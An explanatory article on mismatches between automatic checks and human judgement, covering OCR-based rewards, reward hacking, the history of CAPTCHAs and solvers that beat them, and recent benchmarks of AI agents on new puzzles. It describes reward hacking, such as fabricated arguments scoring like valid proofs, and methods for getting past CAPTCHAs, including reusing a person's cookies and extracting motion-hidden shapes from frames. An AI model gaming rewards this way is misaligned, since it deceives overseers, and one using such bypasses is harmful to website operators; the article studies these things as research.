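# When outputs optimized to pass a machine check look different to people

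## What does it mean for a machine and a person to judge the same output?

Developers often use software to grade what other software produces. A text reader can check that a generated image contains the right words, a test suite can check that generated code returns the right values, and a language model can score an essay in place of a human reader. Automatic grading costs little, and developers use it both to evaluate generators and to train them. The grades do not always match what people report about the same output. Research on this mismatch draws on CAPTCHAs (the distorted-text puzzles websites use to block automated programs), studies of human and machine vision, and work on how AI systems change when they are trained to score well.

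Suppose an image generator is asked to draw a bakery with the word BAKERY on a sign above the door. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of text into a string of characters, returns exactly those six letters, so an automatic check passes the picture. A person notices that the K lacks an arm, the E has four bars and a stray stroke crosses the R. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Text-reading software relies on what is likely in the language, so it reads a malformed letter as the one that would complete a sensible word. It also tends to skip patches too blurred to read with confidence. Zhu and colleagues found both failures in specialist OCR programs and in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

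A machine check and a person can each accept or reject an output, which gives four possible outcomes. For text in an image, the machine accepts the output here if it returns the intended word, and people accept it if they find the word readable and properly formed.

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine check accepts** | A cleanly printed word | The malformed bakery sign |
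| **Machine check rejects** | A distorted-text CAPTCHA | A word too faded for anyone to read |

*reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a project to digitize old books and newspapers that produced examples of three of these cells. Two OCR programs read each scanned page. When they agreed on a word and it was in an English dictionary, both were right 99.74% of the time. The remaining words went to web users as puzzles. One was "morning", which people could recognize in the scan but OCR could not. If six users rejected a word before any spelling had won enough votes, the system discarded it as unreadable. The malformed sign belongs in the cell opposite the CAPTCHA, because the machine succeeds with the sign but the person objects to it.

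### Checks, rewards and reward hacking

A *machine check* is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. One example is running OCR on an output and comparing the resulting text with the prompt. Another is an automated judge, a language or vision-language model that grades outputs in place of a person.

*Human judgement* means what people report when they read, view, hear or rate the same output under stated conditions. Those conditions can change the result. Most people asked what the bakery sign says will answer "bakery" and agree with the OCR program, but they will reject the sign if asked whether it is well made. The result also depends on who is asked. Users passed 96.1% of reCAPTCHA challenges overall, but von Ahn and colleagues found rates as low as 92.6% in some countries where English is not the native language, compared with 97.1% or more in English-speaking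 countries.

*Optimization* is any process that selects or changes outputs to raise a score, from picking the best of many samples to training a model. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by making higher-scoring outputs more probable, and an output's score during training is its *reward*. For text in images, Zhu and colleagues give the usual reward as S = 1 − N_e/N_t, where N_t is the length of the requested string and N_e is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the OCR transcript into the request. The bakery sign has N_e = 0, so it gets the full reward of 1, the same as a flawless sign. If the OCR program had read the damaged K as an X, the reward would have dropped to 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

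Many qualities have no such formula, so developers train a *reward model* to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that every reward of either kind compresses many qualities into a simple score, so different outputs end up with the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, as the two signs do, and the reward then doesn't favor the better one.

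*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving, or while harming, what the designers wanted the reward to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a system doing this is often optimizing its objective exactly as specified, rather than malfunctioning. Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. A formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, applies only where optimizing the imperfect reward lowers expected performance on the true objective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also includes under-investment in qualities that nobody measured. Suppose training against OCR teaches a generator to spell the words on signs correctly but leaves its strokes as bad as before. The signs have improved on balance, so only the broader definition applies.

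A *false acceptance* is an output that passes the machine check but that people judge a failure. False acceptances occur even when nothing has been optimized to pass the check. In the newspaper digitization project, about 0.26% of the words that passed the agreement-and-dictionary check still had a wrong reading.

### Counting the gap

The *gap* is the pass rate under the machine check minus the success rate under human judgement. For example, of 100 invented signs, 60 might pass both, 25 only the machine check, 5 only human judgement, and 10 neither. The machine pass rate is then 85% and the human success rate is 65%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

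The 60 signs that both accept cancel out in the subtraction, so the gap is the number that only the check accepts minus the number that only people accept, here 25 − 5. Errors in opposite directions can therefore offset each other. The table below compares the first batch (A) with two others of the same size. Its last column gives the false-acceptance rate, the share of outputs passed by the check that people judge failures.

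| Batch | Both accept | Only check accepts | Only people accept | Both reject | Pass rate | Human success rate | Gap | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 85% | 65% | 20 points | 29% |
| B | 40 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 65% | 65% | 0 | 38% |
| C | 65 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0% |

Batches B and C have identical pass rates and success rates, and neither has a gap. But the check and the people agree on every sign in C and on only half the signs in B, where someone who relied on the check would put up 25 bad signs and throw away 25 good ones. B also has a worse false-acceptance rate than A, despite A's large gap. Readers cannot tell B from C using only the two overall rates, so a report needs to include the false-acceptance rate as well.

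Vision researchers met the same problem when they compared the accuracy of people and machines. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured whether two observers make mistakes on the same images, beyond the overlap that chance would produce. They used a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which the two agree, and c_exp is the share expected if they were independent. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The formula also works for accept and reject verdicts. In batch B the check and the people agree on 50% of signs, while chance alone would give 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35, or 54.5%, so κ is about −0.10, slightly worse than chance. In batch A it is about 0.24. With both rates fixed at 65%, κ could lie anywhere from −0.54 to 1. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows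 that κ cannot be high when the two rates differ substantially. For rates of 85% and 65%, the maximum is about 0.49.

Real systems can resemble batch B. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image classifiers with human observers and found κ close to zero on line drawings and on pictures in which an object's texture conflicted with its shape. Newer models do better, though unevenly. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 filled silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the consistency that people show with one another. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of it. These experiments show that high accuracy is weak evidence of human-like verdicts on individual items. They tested object naming, so they do not measure how often an automated judge of generated signs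 or essays would err.

### Three senses of "differently"

When a check and a person disagree, the cause may lie in perception, in values or in what the check measures.

People may see something different from the label a machine assigns. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses noise images that classifiers confidently label "crossword puzzle", where a person would describe bars on a swirling background. These images are adversarial examples, inputs deliberately changed or constructed so that a machine misclassifies them. Firestone warns against reading too much into the contrast, because the classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "looks like a crossword but isn't one". The person and the machine may also receive different inputs. Some adversarial changes are too small to alter a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit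 display, so the person sees the original picture.

A person may also perceive the same features as the machine but value them differently. This is easiest to see in prose, where the reader and the judging model are given the same words. Wang and colleagues describe reward models that favor an authoritative tone or heavy formatting because human raters often approved of answers with those features. Another reader can notice the tone and give it no weight. Readers also differ among themselves, and a reward model combines their preferences into one score. Some apparent disagreements between machine and person may therefore be disagreements between that person and the raters.

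People may instead notice a defect that the check doesn't measure. The bakery sign is mainly an example of this. The person and the OCR program read the same word, but the person also sees the shape of the strokes, which is lost when the program converts the image to text. Similarly, a checker that compares only the final answer to a math problem can't detect a fabricated derivation.

The right repair depends on the kind of disagreement. An unmeasured defect requires an additional measurement, while a perceptual difference requires a better reader or a fairer comparison. Neither repair would settle a difference in values, because someone still has to decide whose preferences the score should follow. Real cases can combine all three. If the K on the sign were so damaged that people read it as an X, the case would also involve a perceptual disagreement.

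### The logic of a CAPTCHA

CAPTCHA designers look for tasks on which people succeed and machines fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines it as a program that can generate and grade tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs cannot. The grader is itself a computer program, so it could not pass its own tests. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) compares it to a professor who sets exams that he or she could not pass.

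The program can grade the reply because it starts with the answer, say an image of a known word. It picks a random distortion, applies it and sends the result to the user with a time limit. It then compares the user's reply with the original word. Undoing the distortion is harder than applying it, but the program never has to undo it. For the bakery sign, the prompt also supplies the intended word, but the check must still work out from the picture what the generator drew, and the errors occur in that step.

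The "Public" in CAPTCHA is a security requirement. Von Ahn and colleagues assumed in 2003 that an attacker knows exactly how the test works and lacks only the random choices behind each puzzle. This rules out some tests that would work in practice. For example, a test might mix passages from a secret book with machine-generated paragraphs and ask which ones make sense. An attacker who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI, so the test does not qualify. A quiz that shows undistorted photographs from a public database does not qualify either, because a program could look up the labels. Randomly distorting the photographs can prevent this.

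The remaining claim is that the task is hard for machines. Nobody can prove that no program could do it, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is a program that does. The 2003 paper borrows its approach from cryptography, where a code is secure on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. For a test to count as a CAPTCHA, at least a share α of people must pass it with probability greater than β. It must also be possible to turn any program that passes with probability greater than η into a solution to an AI problem that researchers agree is hard and that no current program solves.

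Even a small advantage for people can be enough to tell them from programs. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its success rate to 1%. People sometimes fail too, so the designer can set m puzzles and require more than k correct answers. Von Ahn and colleagues call this "gap amplification", where the gap is people's success rate β minus programs' success rate η, not the gap in the table above. The number of puzzles needed grows with 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of puzzles.

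The argument held only while the underlying problem stayed unsolved, which the test's inventors saw as an advantage. Either the test would keep programs out, or someone would break it and in doing so solve a useful AI problem. The inventors noted that many AI researchers already expected every such problem to be solved eventually.

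## How did machines come to pass tests meant for people?

Programs could solve distorted-text tests by 2003, about six years after websites began using them. By 2024 researchers were reporting a 100% success rate on Google's image puzzles. The success rates reported in between can't be compared directly, because some are per word, some per puzzle and some per visit to a website. Few of the studies tested people and programs on the same items.

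### Distorted text

The search engine AltaVista introduced a distorted-text test in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk. Programs were also signing up for thousands of Yahoo's free email accounts a minute and sending junk mail from them, so Yahoo adopted EZ-Gimpy, which shows one distorted word on a cluttered background. A harder test, Gimpy, overlaps several words and requires the user to type any three.

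In 2003 Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, reported programs that could pass both EZ-Gimpy and Gimpy. Their best result on EZ-Gimpy was 176 correct words out of 191 images, or 92%. On 24 Gimpy images, their program found at least one word 92% of the time, at least two words 75% of the time, and the required three words 33% of the time. A 33% pass rate would be poor for a person, but it was enough to defeat the test because a program can try thousands of times. The task was also easier because the programs chose their answers from the lists of words the tests used, which had 561 words for EZ-Gimpy and 411 for Gimpy.

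In the reCAPTCHA project, von Ahn and colleagues paired each scanned word that OCR had failed to read with a control word that was already known. The control word tested whether the user could read, and the project accepted a reading of the unknown word when users agreed on it. National Geographic's *Using our powers for good* describes an early trial on 50 New York Times articles totaling just over 24,000 words. reCAPTCHA users got 216 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%, while standard OCR was 83.5% accurate, with roughly 4,000 errors.

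Words chosen this way were sure to be hard for the OCR programs of the day, but later programs might read them easily. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and a few years later its researchers largely solved the text puzzles. The neural network described in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) correctly transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test images from reCAPTCHA's hardest category, each showing one of the two words in a puzzle.

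A similar system, trained on photographs of house numbers, got only 96.03% of the numbers right, so ordinary house numbers were harder for this kind of system to read than text distorted to stop machines. Training data may explain part of the difference, since the researchers had millions of CAPTCHA images and only about 200,000 house numbers. They concluded that distorted text alone had become a much weaker test, but argued that reCAPTCHA as a whole remained effective because it also used other evidence about the user.

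### Image grids

*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) reports that Google began replacing distorted text with Street View photographs in 2012. Google completed the change in 2014 with reCAPTCHA v2. Users first tick a box to confirm they are not a robot. If Google's software does not clear them, it shows them a grid of pictures in which they must select, say, every square that contains a motorcycle.

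In 2016 Sivakorn and colleagues built a program that solved 70.8% of Google's image reCAPTCHA puzzles. Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, built one that solved 83.25%, or 656 of 788. It solved about 85% of the more common type of puzzle and 71% of the other.

*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported a 100% success rate, meaning that Google accepted the program as human in every session run with the final set-up. The program's image classifier chose the right category out of 13 for 82.4% of test images. A session could include several puzzles, and the program skipped those with objects it had not learned to find. The earlier figure of about 70% counts individual puzzles, so the rise to 100% overstates how much machine vision improved.

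Plesner and colleagues also compared the program with a person, though only one. The program needed an average of 2.71 puzzles per session and the person needed 3.50, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.11). Google usually gave the person grids in which new pictures replace the ones already clicked, while it usually gave the program grids that stay the same. The experiment therefore shows that Google's system let both through after a similar number of puzzles, but not which of them was better at recognizing the pictures.

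### The designer's dilemma

Designers can respond to better programs by making puzzles harder, but a distortion that hides a word from a machine tends to hide it from people too. Two years after the first Gimpy results, *Building segmentation based human friendly human interaction proofs* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) described an arms race in which the tests got harder for genuine users while attackers got better at breaking them.

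Suppose a website wants at least 90% of people and at most 1% of attempts by programs to pass its test. The table below uses invented pass rates for five levels of distortion and three generations of program.

| Distortion level | People | Early program | Better program | Later program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 20% | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | 97% | 1% | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.1% | 1% | 60% |
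| 4 | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The website can use level 2 or 3 against the early program, but only level 3 against the better one. No level meets both requirements against the later program, since level 5 would stop it but would also turn away almost half of the people. The lowest usable level rises as programs keep improving, while the highest stays about the same because people read distorted text about as well as before.

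Gap amplification, which uses many puzzles to tell people from programs, can help while people still have an advantage. But if that advantage falls from 80 percentage points to 8, the test needs about 100 times as many puzzles. Once programs do better than people, adding puzzles makes the test worse. Rejecting high scorers wouldn't solve this, because a program can give wrong answers on purpose.

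Another approach is to find a distortion that is harder for machines than for people. To read a distorted word, a person or program has to separate the characters and then recognize each one. Chellapilla and colleagues found that computers were much better than people at recognizing characters that had already been separated, so bending individual letters further would mostly make the test harder for people. They proposed making the characters hard to separate instead, because people were still better at that step. The 99.8% result in 2013 suggests that this advantage did not last. Designers have also tried adding noise aimed at particular image classifiers, but they have to tune it to each one.

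### How often people pass

By 2010, many people found the CAPTCHAs in use difficult. Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010), in *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, collected puzzles from 13 popular visual schemes, all using distorted text, and 8 audio schemes. They gathered more than 318,000 answers, mostly from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three Turk workers attempted each puzzle, and all three gave the same answer to 71% of the visual puzzles and 31% of the audio ones. Agreement on the visual schemes ranged from 93% for the payment company Authorize.net to 35% for the Russian email provider Mail.ru, which filled the background with the outlines of other letters.

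The researchers did not have the correct answers, so they estimated accuracy from agreement. If all three people agreed, they counted three correct answers. They counted two if there were two different answers, and one if everyone disagreed. For Mail.ru the calculation is:

34.6% + (2/3 × 41.0%) + (1/3 × 24.4%) ≈ 70%

Bursztein and colleagues call this estimate optimistic because people can agree on a wrong answer. They also used it to estimate how long a user would spend on a puzzle, including retries. If one attempt takes t seconds and succeeds with probability a, the expected total time is t/a. A Mail.ru puzzle took 12.8 seconds per attempt, so the expected total was about 18 seconds.

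Human pass rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. The study estimated 93% accuracy on eBay's visual puzzles, but eBay's own records for about 14 million CAPTCHAs in one week showed 98.5%. On the real site, users could ask for a different puzzle before answering. The gap was larger for reCAPTCHA. All three workers agreed only 43% of the time, although reCAPTCHA's operators had earlier reported a pass rate of 96.1%. This is probably because the workers had to agree on both words, while a user on a real website could misread the unknown word and still pass by getting the control word right.

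*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) studied a newer set of tests. Its 1,400 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The researchers compared the results with success rates for programs and concluded that programs could beat people on speed and accuracy. They did not run any programs themselves but took the program figures from earlier papers, including the 2016 study by Sivakorn and colleagues and a 2021 study by Hossen and Hei of hCaptcha, a rival image-based service.

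| CAPTCHA | People | Programs | Origin of the program figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 images | 81% | 85% | Hossen and colleagues, 2020 |
| hCaptcha images | 71–81% | 98% | Hossen and Hei, 2021 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox | 71–85% | 100% | Sivakorn and colleagues, 2016 |

The people and the programs were given different puzzles. In the first row, the participants read text from three Chinese websites, including one test with moving characters, while the program had read still images from reCAPTCHA about a decade earlier. In the two image rows, people and programs were at least tested on the same services, but at different times and on different pictures.

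The columns also measure different things. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues measured how often participants agreed with one another rather than scoring answers against a key. Ignoring capitalization raised agreement from 84% to 93% on the simplest text and from 62% to 90% on the moving text, so many of the apparent mistakes were differences only in case. In the checkbox row, the human figure is the share of participants whom Google let through without an image puzzle. Google asked the others for more evidence, though they had not misread anything.

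Searles, Prapty and Tsudik tested people under more natural conditions. For 13 months they ran reCAPTCHA v2 on a real service for creating accounts and recovering passwords at the University of California, Irvine. The 3,625 users they could identify, nearly all students, learned about the study only after it ended. Users passed 1,890 of 2,033 image puzzles, or 93%, according to Google's records.

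The students' 93% is well above the 81% for Mechanical Turk workers, and also above the 85% in the table for programs on reCAPTCHA v2 images. Whether people or programs do better on these puzzles therefore depends on which human study is used. Both human figures include results from reCAPTCHA's easiest setting, and the Turk workers did no better on it than on the hardest, so the setting probably doesn't explain the difference. The students were young, used the web a lot and needed the account, which may have helped. Their score could be too high for the general public, and the Turk workers' score could be too low for people who care about the outcome.

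### Equal scores and different readers

Even a perfectly matched comparison of pass rates would not show whether people and programs failed the same puzzles. As with the invented batches of signs, two totals can be equal even when the results for individual items differ, and none of the comparisons above reports which puzzles people and programs both got wrong.

A person and a program can also reach the same answer from different information. Mori and Malik cut letter-sized patches out of Gimpy images and found them nearly impossible to read, though the whole words were clear. People use the rest of the word to make sense of a damaged letter. The program could do something similar, but it also had the list of 411 possible answers. If the designer had used a word outside the list, a person could still have read it, but the program could not have given the right answer.

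Reading distorted text takes two steps, separating the characters and recognizing them, and a program and a person could also get equal scores while failing mostly at different steps. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) starts from the premise that computers recognize characters better than they separate them. A program might make most of its mistakes where letters touch, while a person makes them where single letters are badly bent. Their scores could match on one set of puzzles but differ as soon as a designer changed the spacing.

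A program can pass a CAPTCHA by identifying the word in the picture, without judging whether the letters are well made. Developers who train a program on distorted words reward it for recovering the intended word despite the damage. Such a program should read the malformed bakery sign as "bakery", but its training didn't require it to detect the K's missing arm. Success on CAPTCHAs is therefore no evidence that a program will catch malformed letters, and it is some reason to expect the program to overlook them.

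### From perception to behavior

As programs got better at reading text and recognizing pictures, websites needed another way to identify people. Attackers could also pay people to take tests of perception. Bursztein and colleagues bought answers from one puzzle-solving service at half a cent per puzzle. A website can't use harder pictures to tell a genuine customer from someone who solves puzzles for a spammer, since both are human.

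The reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox relies instead on information about the user's browser and behavior, including cookies, browsing history and mouse movements. At Irvine, Google's software accepted 80% of sessions on the checkbox alone. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that these took 1.85 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 seconds when an image puzzle followed. In a later survey of 108 of the users, about 40% of those who had seen the image puzzles found them annoying, while fewer than 10% said the same of the checkbox. In 2018 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a risk score and lets the website decide whether to ask for anything more.

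These signals do not test perception. When Plesner and colleagues gave their program a real person's cookies and browsing history, the average number of puzzles it had to solve fell from 8.38 to 2.71, although it was no better at recognizing pictures. In the Irvine data, solving times suggest that first-year students got image puzzles in about 38% of their sessions and final-year students in about 13%. The older students presumably don't see better, but they may have built up more browsing history that Google's software trusted, though the researchers did not test this.

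Researchers disagree about how much protection behavioral checks provide. Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAs "in the Wild"*, argue that programs can now imitate people well enough to defeat them. They point to the 100% success rate on the checkbox in 2016, and their field study also cites a 97% success rate against reCAPTCHA v3 in 2019. But Google can change its rules without notice, so old results are weak evidence about the current system. One experiment by Plesner and colleagues also provides some evidence that the checks work. Google's software accepted their program for about 20 sessions, then kept giving it puzzles until the researchers stopped after nearly 200.

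Searles and Tsudik also say that the name CAPTCHA no longer fits. The original definition assumed that an attacker would know exactly how the test worked, but a behavioral check depends partly on secret rules. It can also fail a person with perfect eyesight because a new or private browser has no history. Plesner and colleagues note that websites using v3 often send such people back to the v2 image puzzles.

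## Which tests still separate people from machines?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several kinds of puzzle that most people could solve and the best AI models of the time could not. Almost all of these puzzles were new, and in the largest collection the designers kept only those that a model had failed. The earlier programs that beat Google's image grids worked only on that test, while most of the newer studies use general-purpose models. Some of these models answer questions about a picture or a recording. Others work as *agents*, operating a web browser: the model receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a drag, and then gets a new screenshot.

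### Logic puzzles

Once programs could recognize objects, CAPTCHA companies began using puzzles that also require some reasoning. In one called Bingo, the user swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark for agents by Luo and colleagues, includes puzzles of this kind. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the benchmark's results as 93.3% for people and 40.0% for the best agent.

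Newer models did much better on some of these puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) tested models released in late 2025. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on a puzzle that asks the user to select an animal, and models passed Bingo 80–90% of the time. These scores are for single puzzle types, while the earlier 40% was an overall score, so comparing them overstates how much agents improved in a year.

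Liu and colleagues followed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 through a Bingo puzzle. It took a screenshot, wrote out the contents of each row, searched for a swap that would complete a row, clicked the two cells and submitted. Only reading the screenshot depended heavily on vision. The rest was a short search through possible moves, which computers do well, and the agent could check each step before taking the next.

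### Next-Gen CAPTCHAs

Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new types of puzzle, which they call families. In one, the user counts the holes in a set of shapes. Others involve folding a flat pattern into a cube, assembling a jigsaw, or clicking red dots as they appear. For 25 of the families, a program generates each puzzle and its answer, as in the original CAPTCHAs. People put together the puzzles for the other two.

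The full benchmark has 519 puzzles, and a smaller version has 135, five from each family. The researchers used the smaller version for the two slowest models. Each model had one attempt per puzzle.

| Who was tested | Attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with a computing background | 268 | 98.8% |
| People without one | 216 | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 3.2% |
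| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 1.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 519 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 0.9% |

The order of the models means little because they solved so few puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved eight of the 135 (5.9%) and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four (3.0%). In a separate comparison using the same puzzles and agent software, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only two. The difference between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

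The human success rate depends on who took part. The 98.8% comes from regular computer users with a computing background, who had no time limit and took 31 seconds on average. The hardest family took them about two minutes. The 85.2% comes from eight people with other backgrounds, who each tried one puzzle from every family. Their scores ranged from 66.7%, for a participant in their eighties, to 92.6%. A website that gave similar visitors one puzzle each would turn away about one in seven.

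Liu and colleagues argue that cost also protects websites. GPT-5.2's run cost about $3,100, or roughly $390 for each puzzle it solved, and models that reason at length could spend 16 to 77 minutes on a single puzzle. But an attacker could use a cheaper model. Gemini 3 Flash's run cost $6.50 in total, or about 40 cents per solved puzzle. That is still much more than the half a cent per puzzle that Bursztein and colleagues paid a solving service in 2010, so hiring people might remain cheaper.

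### Puzzles selected for disagreement

The researchers began with candidate puzzle families aimed at known weaknesses of AI models and produced about 20 trial puzzles for each. They kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of its trial puzzles and people passed more than 90% of a random ten. The puzzles are therefore not a representative sample of visual tasks.

As a made-up example, suppose designers try out 100 task families. People and the model both do well on 70, both struggle on 10, and only the model fails on the other 20. The filter keeps those 20, on which people score near 100% and the model near zero. The headline result would look the same if the model alone had failed on 2 families, or on 80. The benchmark therefore shows that such tasks exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The scanned words in the original reCAPTCHA had the same limitation, because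 the project used only words that OCR had failed to read.

Selection explains only part of the low scores, though. The filter would have let through families on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 25%, but its final score was 3.2%. The other five models played no part in the filtering and did about as badly, so the puzzles' difficulty is not just due to the quirks of one model. But all six ran on the same agent software and may have shared some of its weaknesses.

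These results are also for models from late 2025. The Bingo scores show how quickly such results can go out of date, so a failure by GPT-5.2 is weak evidence about later models.

### Seeing, remembering and acting

To solve a puzzle on a web page, an agent has to see what is there, remember what it has learned, and carry out the right action. A pass rate doesn't show which of these went wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that agents struggle mostly to interact with the page, such as locating the right target, keeping track of the puzzle between steps, and choosing the right kind of action.

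The main example is a jigsaw. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash scrolled to the puzzle, examined it, and clicked "Submit" at the sixth step without dragging a piece. An agent that fails this way may still have seen the pieces clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of the five ordinary jigsaws it tried, so at least one agent could drag pieces.

The red-dot family provides better evidence because the researchers ran an experiment on it. They had Gemini 3 Pro read the code behind each family and write a hint for solving it, then gave the hints to Gemini 3 Flash. Flash's score on the red dots rose from 15% to 100%. Evidently, the model could already see and click the dots but had lacked a workable method.

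The hints did little for the other puzzles. The overall pass rate rose from 3.2% to 6.4%, a gain of about 17 puzzles, and the red dots alone account for 17. Some of the other families went up by a puzzle or two and some went down. So for most of the benchmark, either not knowing what to do wasn't the main obstacle, or the hints weren't good enough to remove it.

In the hole-counting family, the problem seems to be perception instead. All six models scored 0%, probably because they miscounted. The puzzle is a still image, and the answer is a number, which any agent that can fill in a web form can enter. Poor dragging therefore can't explain the score, and a memory failure is unlikely because the shapes remain on the screen.

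On older CAPTCHAs, the agent tended to have higher pass rates on puzzle types where it took more steps, and lower pass rates on those where it reasoned at greater length. On the new puzzles, neither was related to success. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that more deliberation does not help, but almost every score on those puzzles is close to zero, so success hardly varies enough to correlate with other measurements.

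Gemini 3 Flash passed more often when it could reason more before acting, but it still nearly always failed. Its pass rate rose from 0.6% with minimal reasoning to 3.2% with the most, when it produced an average of 18,500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

The agent software also made some difference. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, CrewAI solved none of the 135 puzzles, Browser-Use solved two and Claude Cowork solved six. Researchers could test seeing and acting separately by showing a model the puzzle and asking for the solution in words, then giving it the correct solution to enter on the page. A model that failed only the first test would have a problem with perception or reasoning, and one that failed only the second would have a problem with action.

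### Shapes that appear only in motion

Six of the 27 puzzle families hide a shape in visual noise. The specks inside the outline move differently from those around it, so a person watching the animation sees a circle or a letter, but any single frame shows only specks. People solved all the test puzzles in five of these families and 90% in the sixth, a jigsaw. No model scored above 10% in any of them, and all six models scored zero when asked to read text hidden this way.

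The agents were at a disadvantage on these puzzles because they received a screenshot at each step instead of a video. A person who saw only one frame would presumably fail too. The puzzles are a fair test of whether such an agent can get past a website's check, but not of whether a model can perceive motion.

The protection these puzzles offer is limited because they reach the browser as animated image files, which a program can save and take apart. Software that compares successive frames might recover the hidden outline, since the file contains the difference in motion that defines it. An attacker could then give the agent a still picture of the shape. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack, so it is unclear how well it would work.

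### Questions about space

Kharlamova and colleagues tested spatial reasoning without requiring models to operate a web page. Their program builds a simple three-dimensional scene, calculates the correct answer from its geometry, and then draws the scene. It also adds wrong answers that are nearly right, such as an object rotated the wrong way. The benchmark has 1,050 questions of seven types, including ones about unfolded shapes and the direction of the sun.

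The best of ten models on a set of spatial questions, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 31.0% correctly, when guessing would give 21.4%. People answered 89.5% of a 70-question subset correctly. The paper also reports a human rate of 99.8%, but the lower figure is broken down by type of ability. People did about as well on a set of Google reCAPTCHA puzzles, at 86.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.3% on those puzzles and 29.0% on the spatial questions.

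Models did better on some kinds of questions than others. On questions about spatial perception, such as telling left from right from a given reference point, o4-mini scored 60%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. On questions that required several mental transformations in a row, it scored 25.3%, about the same as guessing. People also found these the hardest, but still got 83.3% right. Claude Opus 4 got 7.1%, a third of what guessing would give, which suggests that it often failed to return a usable answer.

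The models only had to choose an answer, so their failures must come from perceiving the scene or reasoning about it, not from dragging and clicking. This supports interpreting the hole-counting result as a perception problem, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

A test that programs pass 31% of the time would be a weak barrier on its own. A website could require three correct answers in a row, which would cut o4-mini's success rate to about 3% if the questions were independent, but would also cut people's to about 72%. This method, called gap amplification, works better when people hardly ever fail a single question.

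Kharlamova and colleagues also compare their benchmark with several others. They report that people passed IllusionCAPTCHA, a 2025 test by Ding and colleagues based on visual illusions, 87% of the time, while the best model scored 0%. On MCA-Bench, another 2025 collection, the best model scored 99.5% and people scored 98.0%. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from the original paper's procedure, but it does show that new puzzles aren't always hard for machines.

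### ASCII art and overlapping voices

In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) tested two tasks that people might find easy because human vision and hearing are well adapted to them. The first was reading ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form the outlines of large letters. Each of the 500 puzzles spelled a random string of 7 to 15 letters and digits in one of more than 50 styles. Models received the puzzles as text or as images.

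None of the models read any string correctly from the text version. On the image version, Gemini 3 Flash read 0.16% of strings correctly and the others read none. These figures understate how well the models read, because one wrong character fails the whole string. Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the image version were 55% similar to the correct ones on average. A reader that gets each character right 55% of the time would get a ten-character string completely right about once in 400 attempts.

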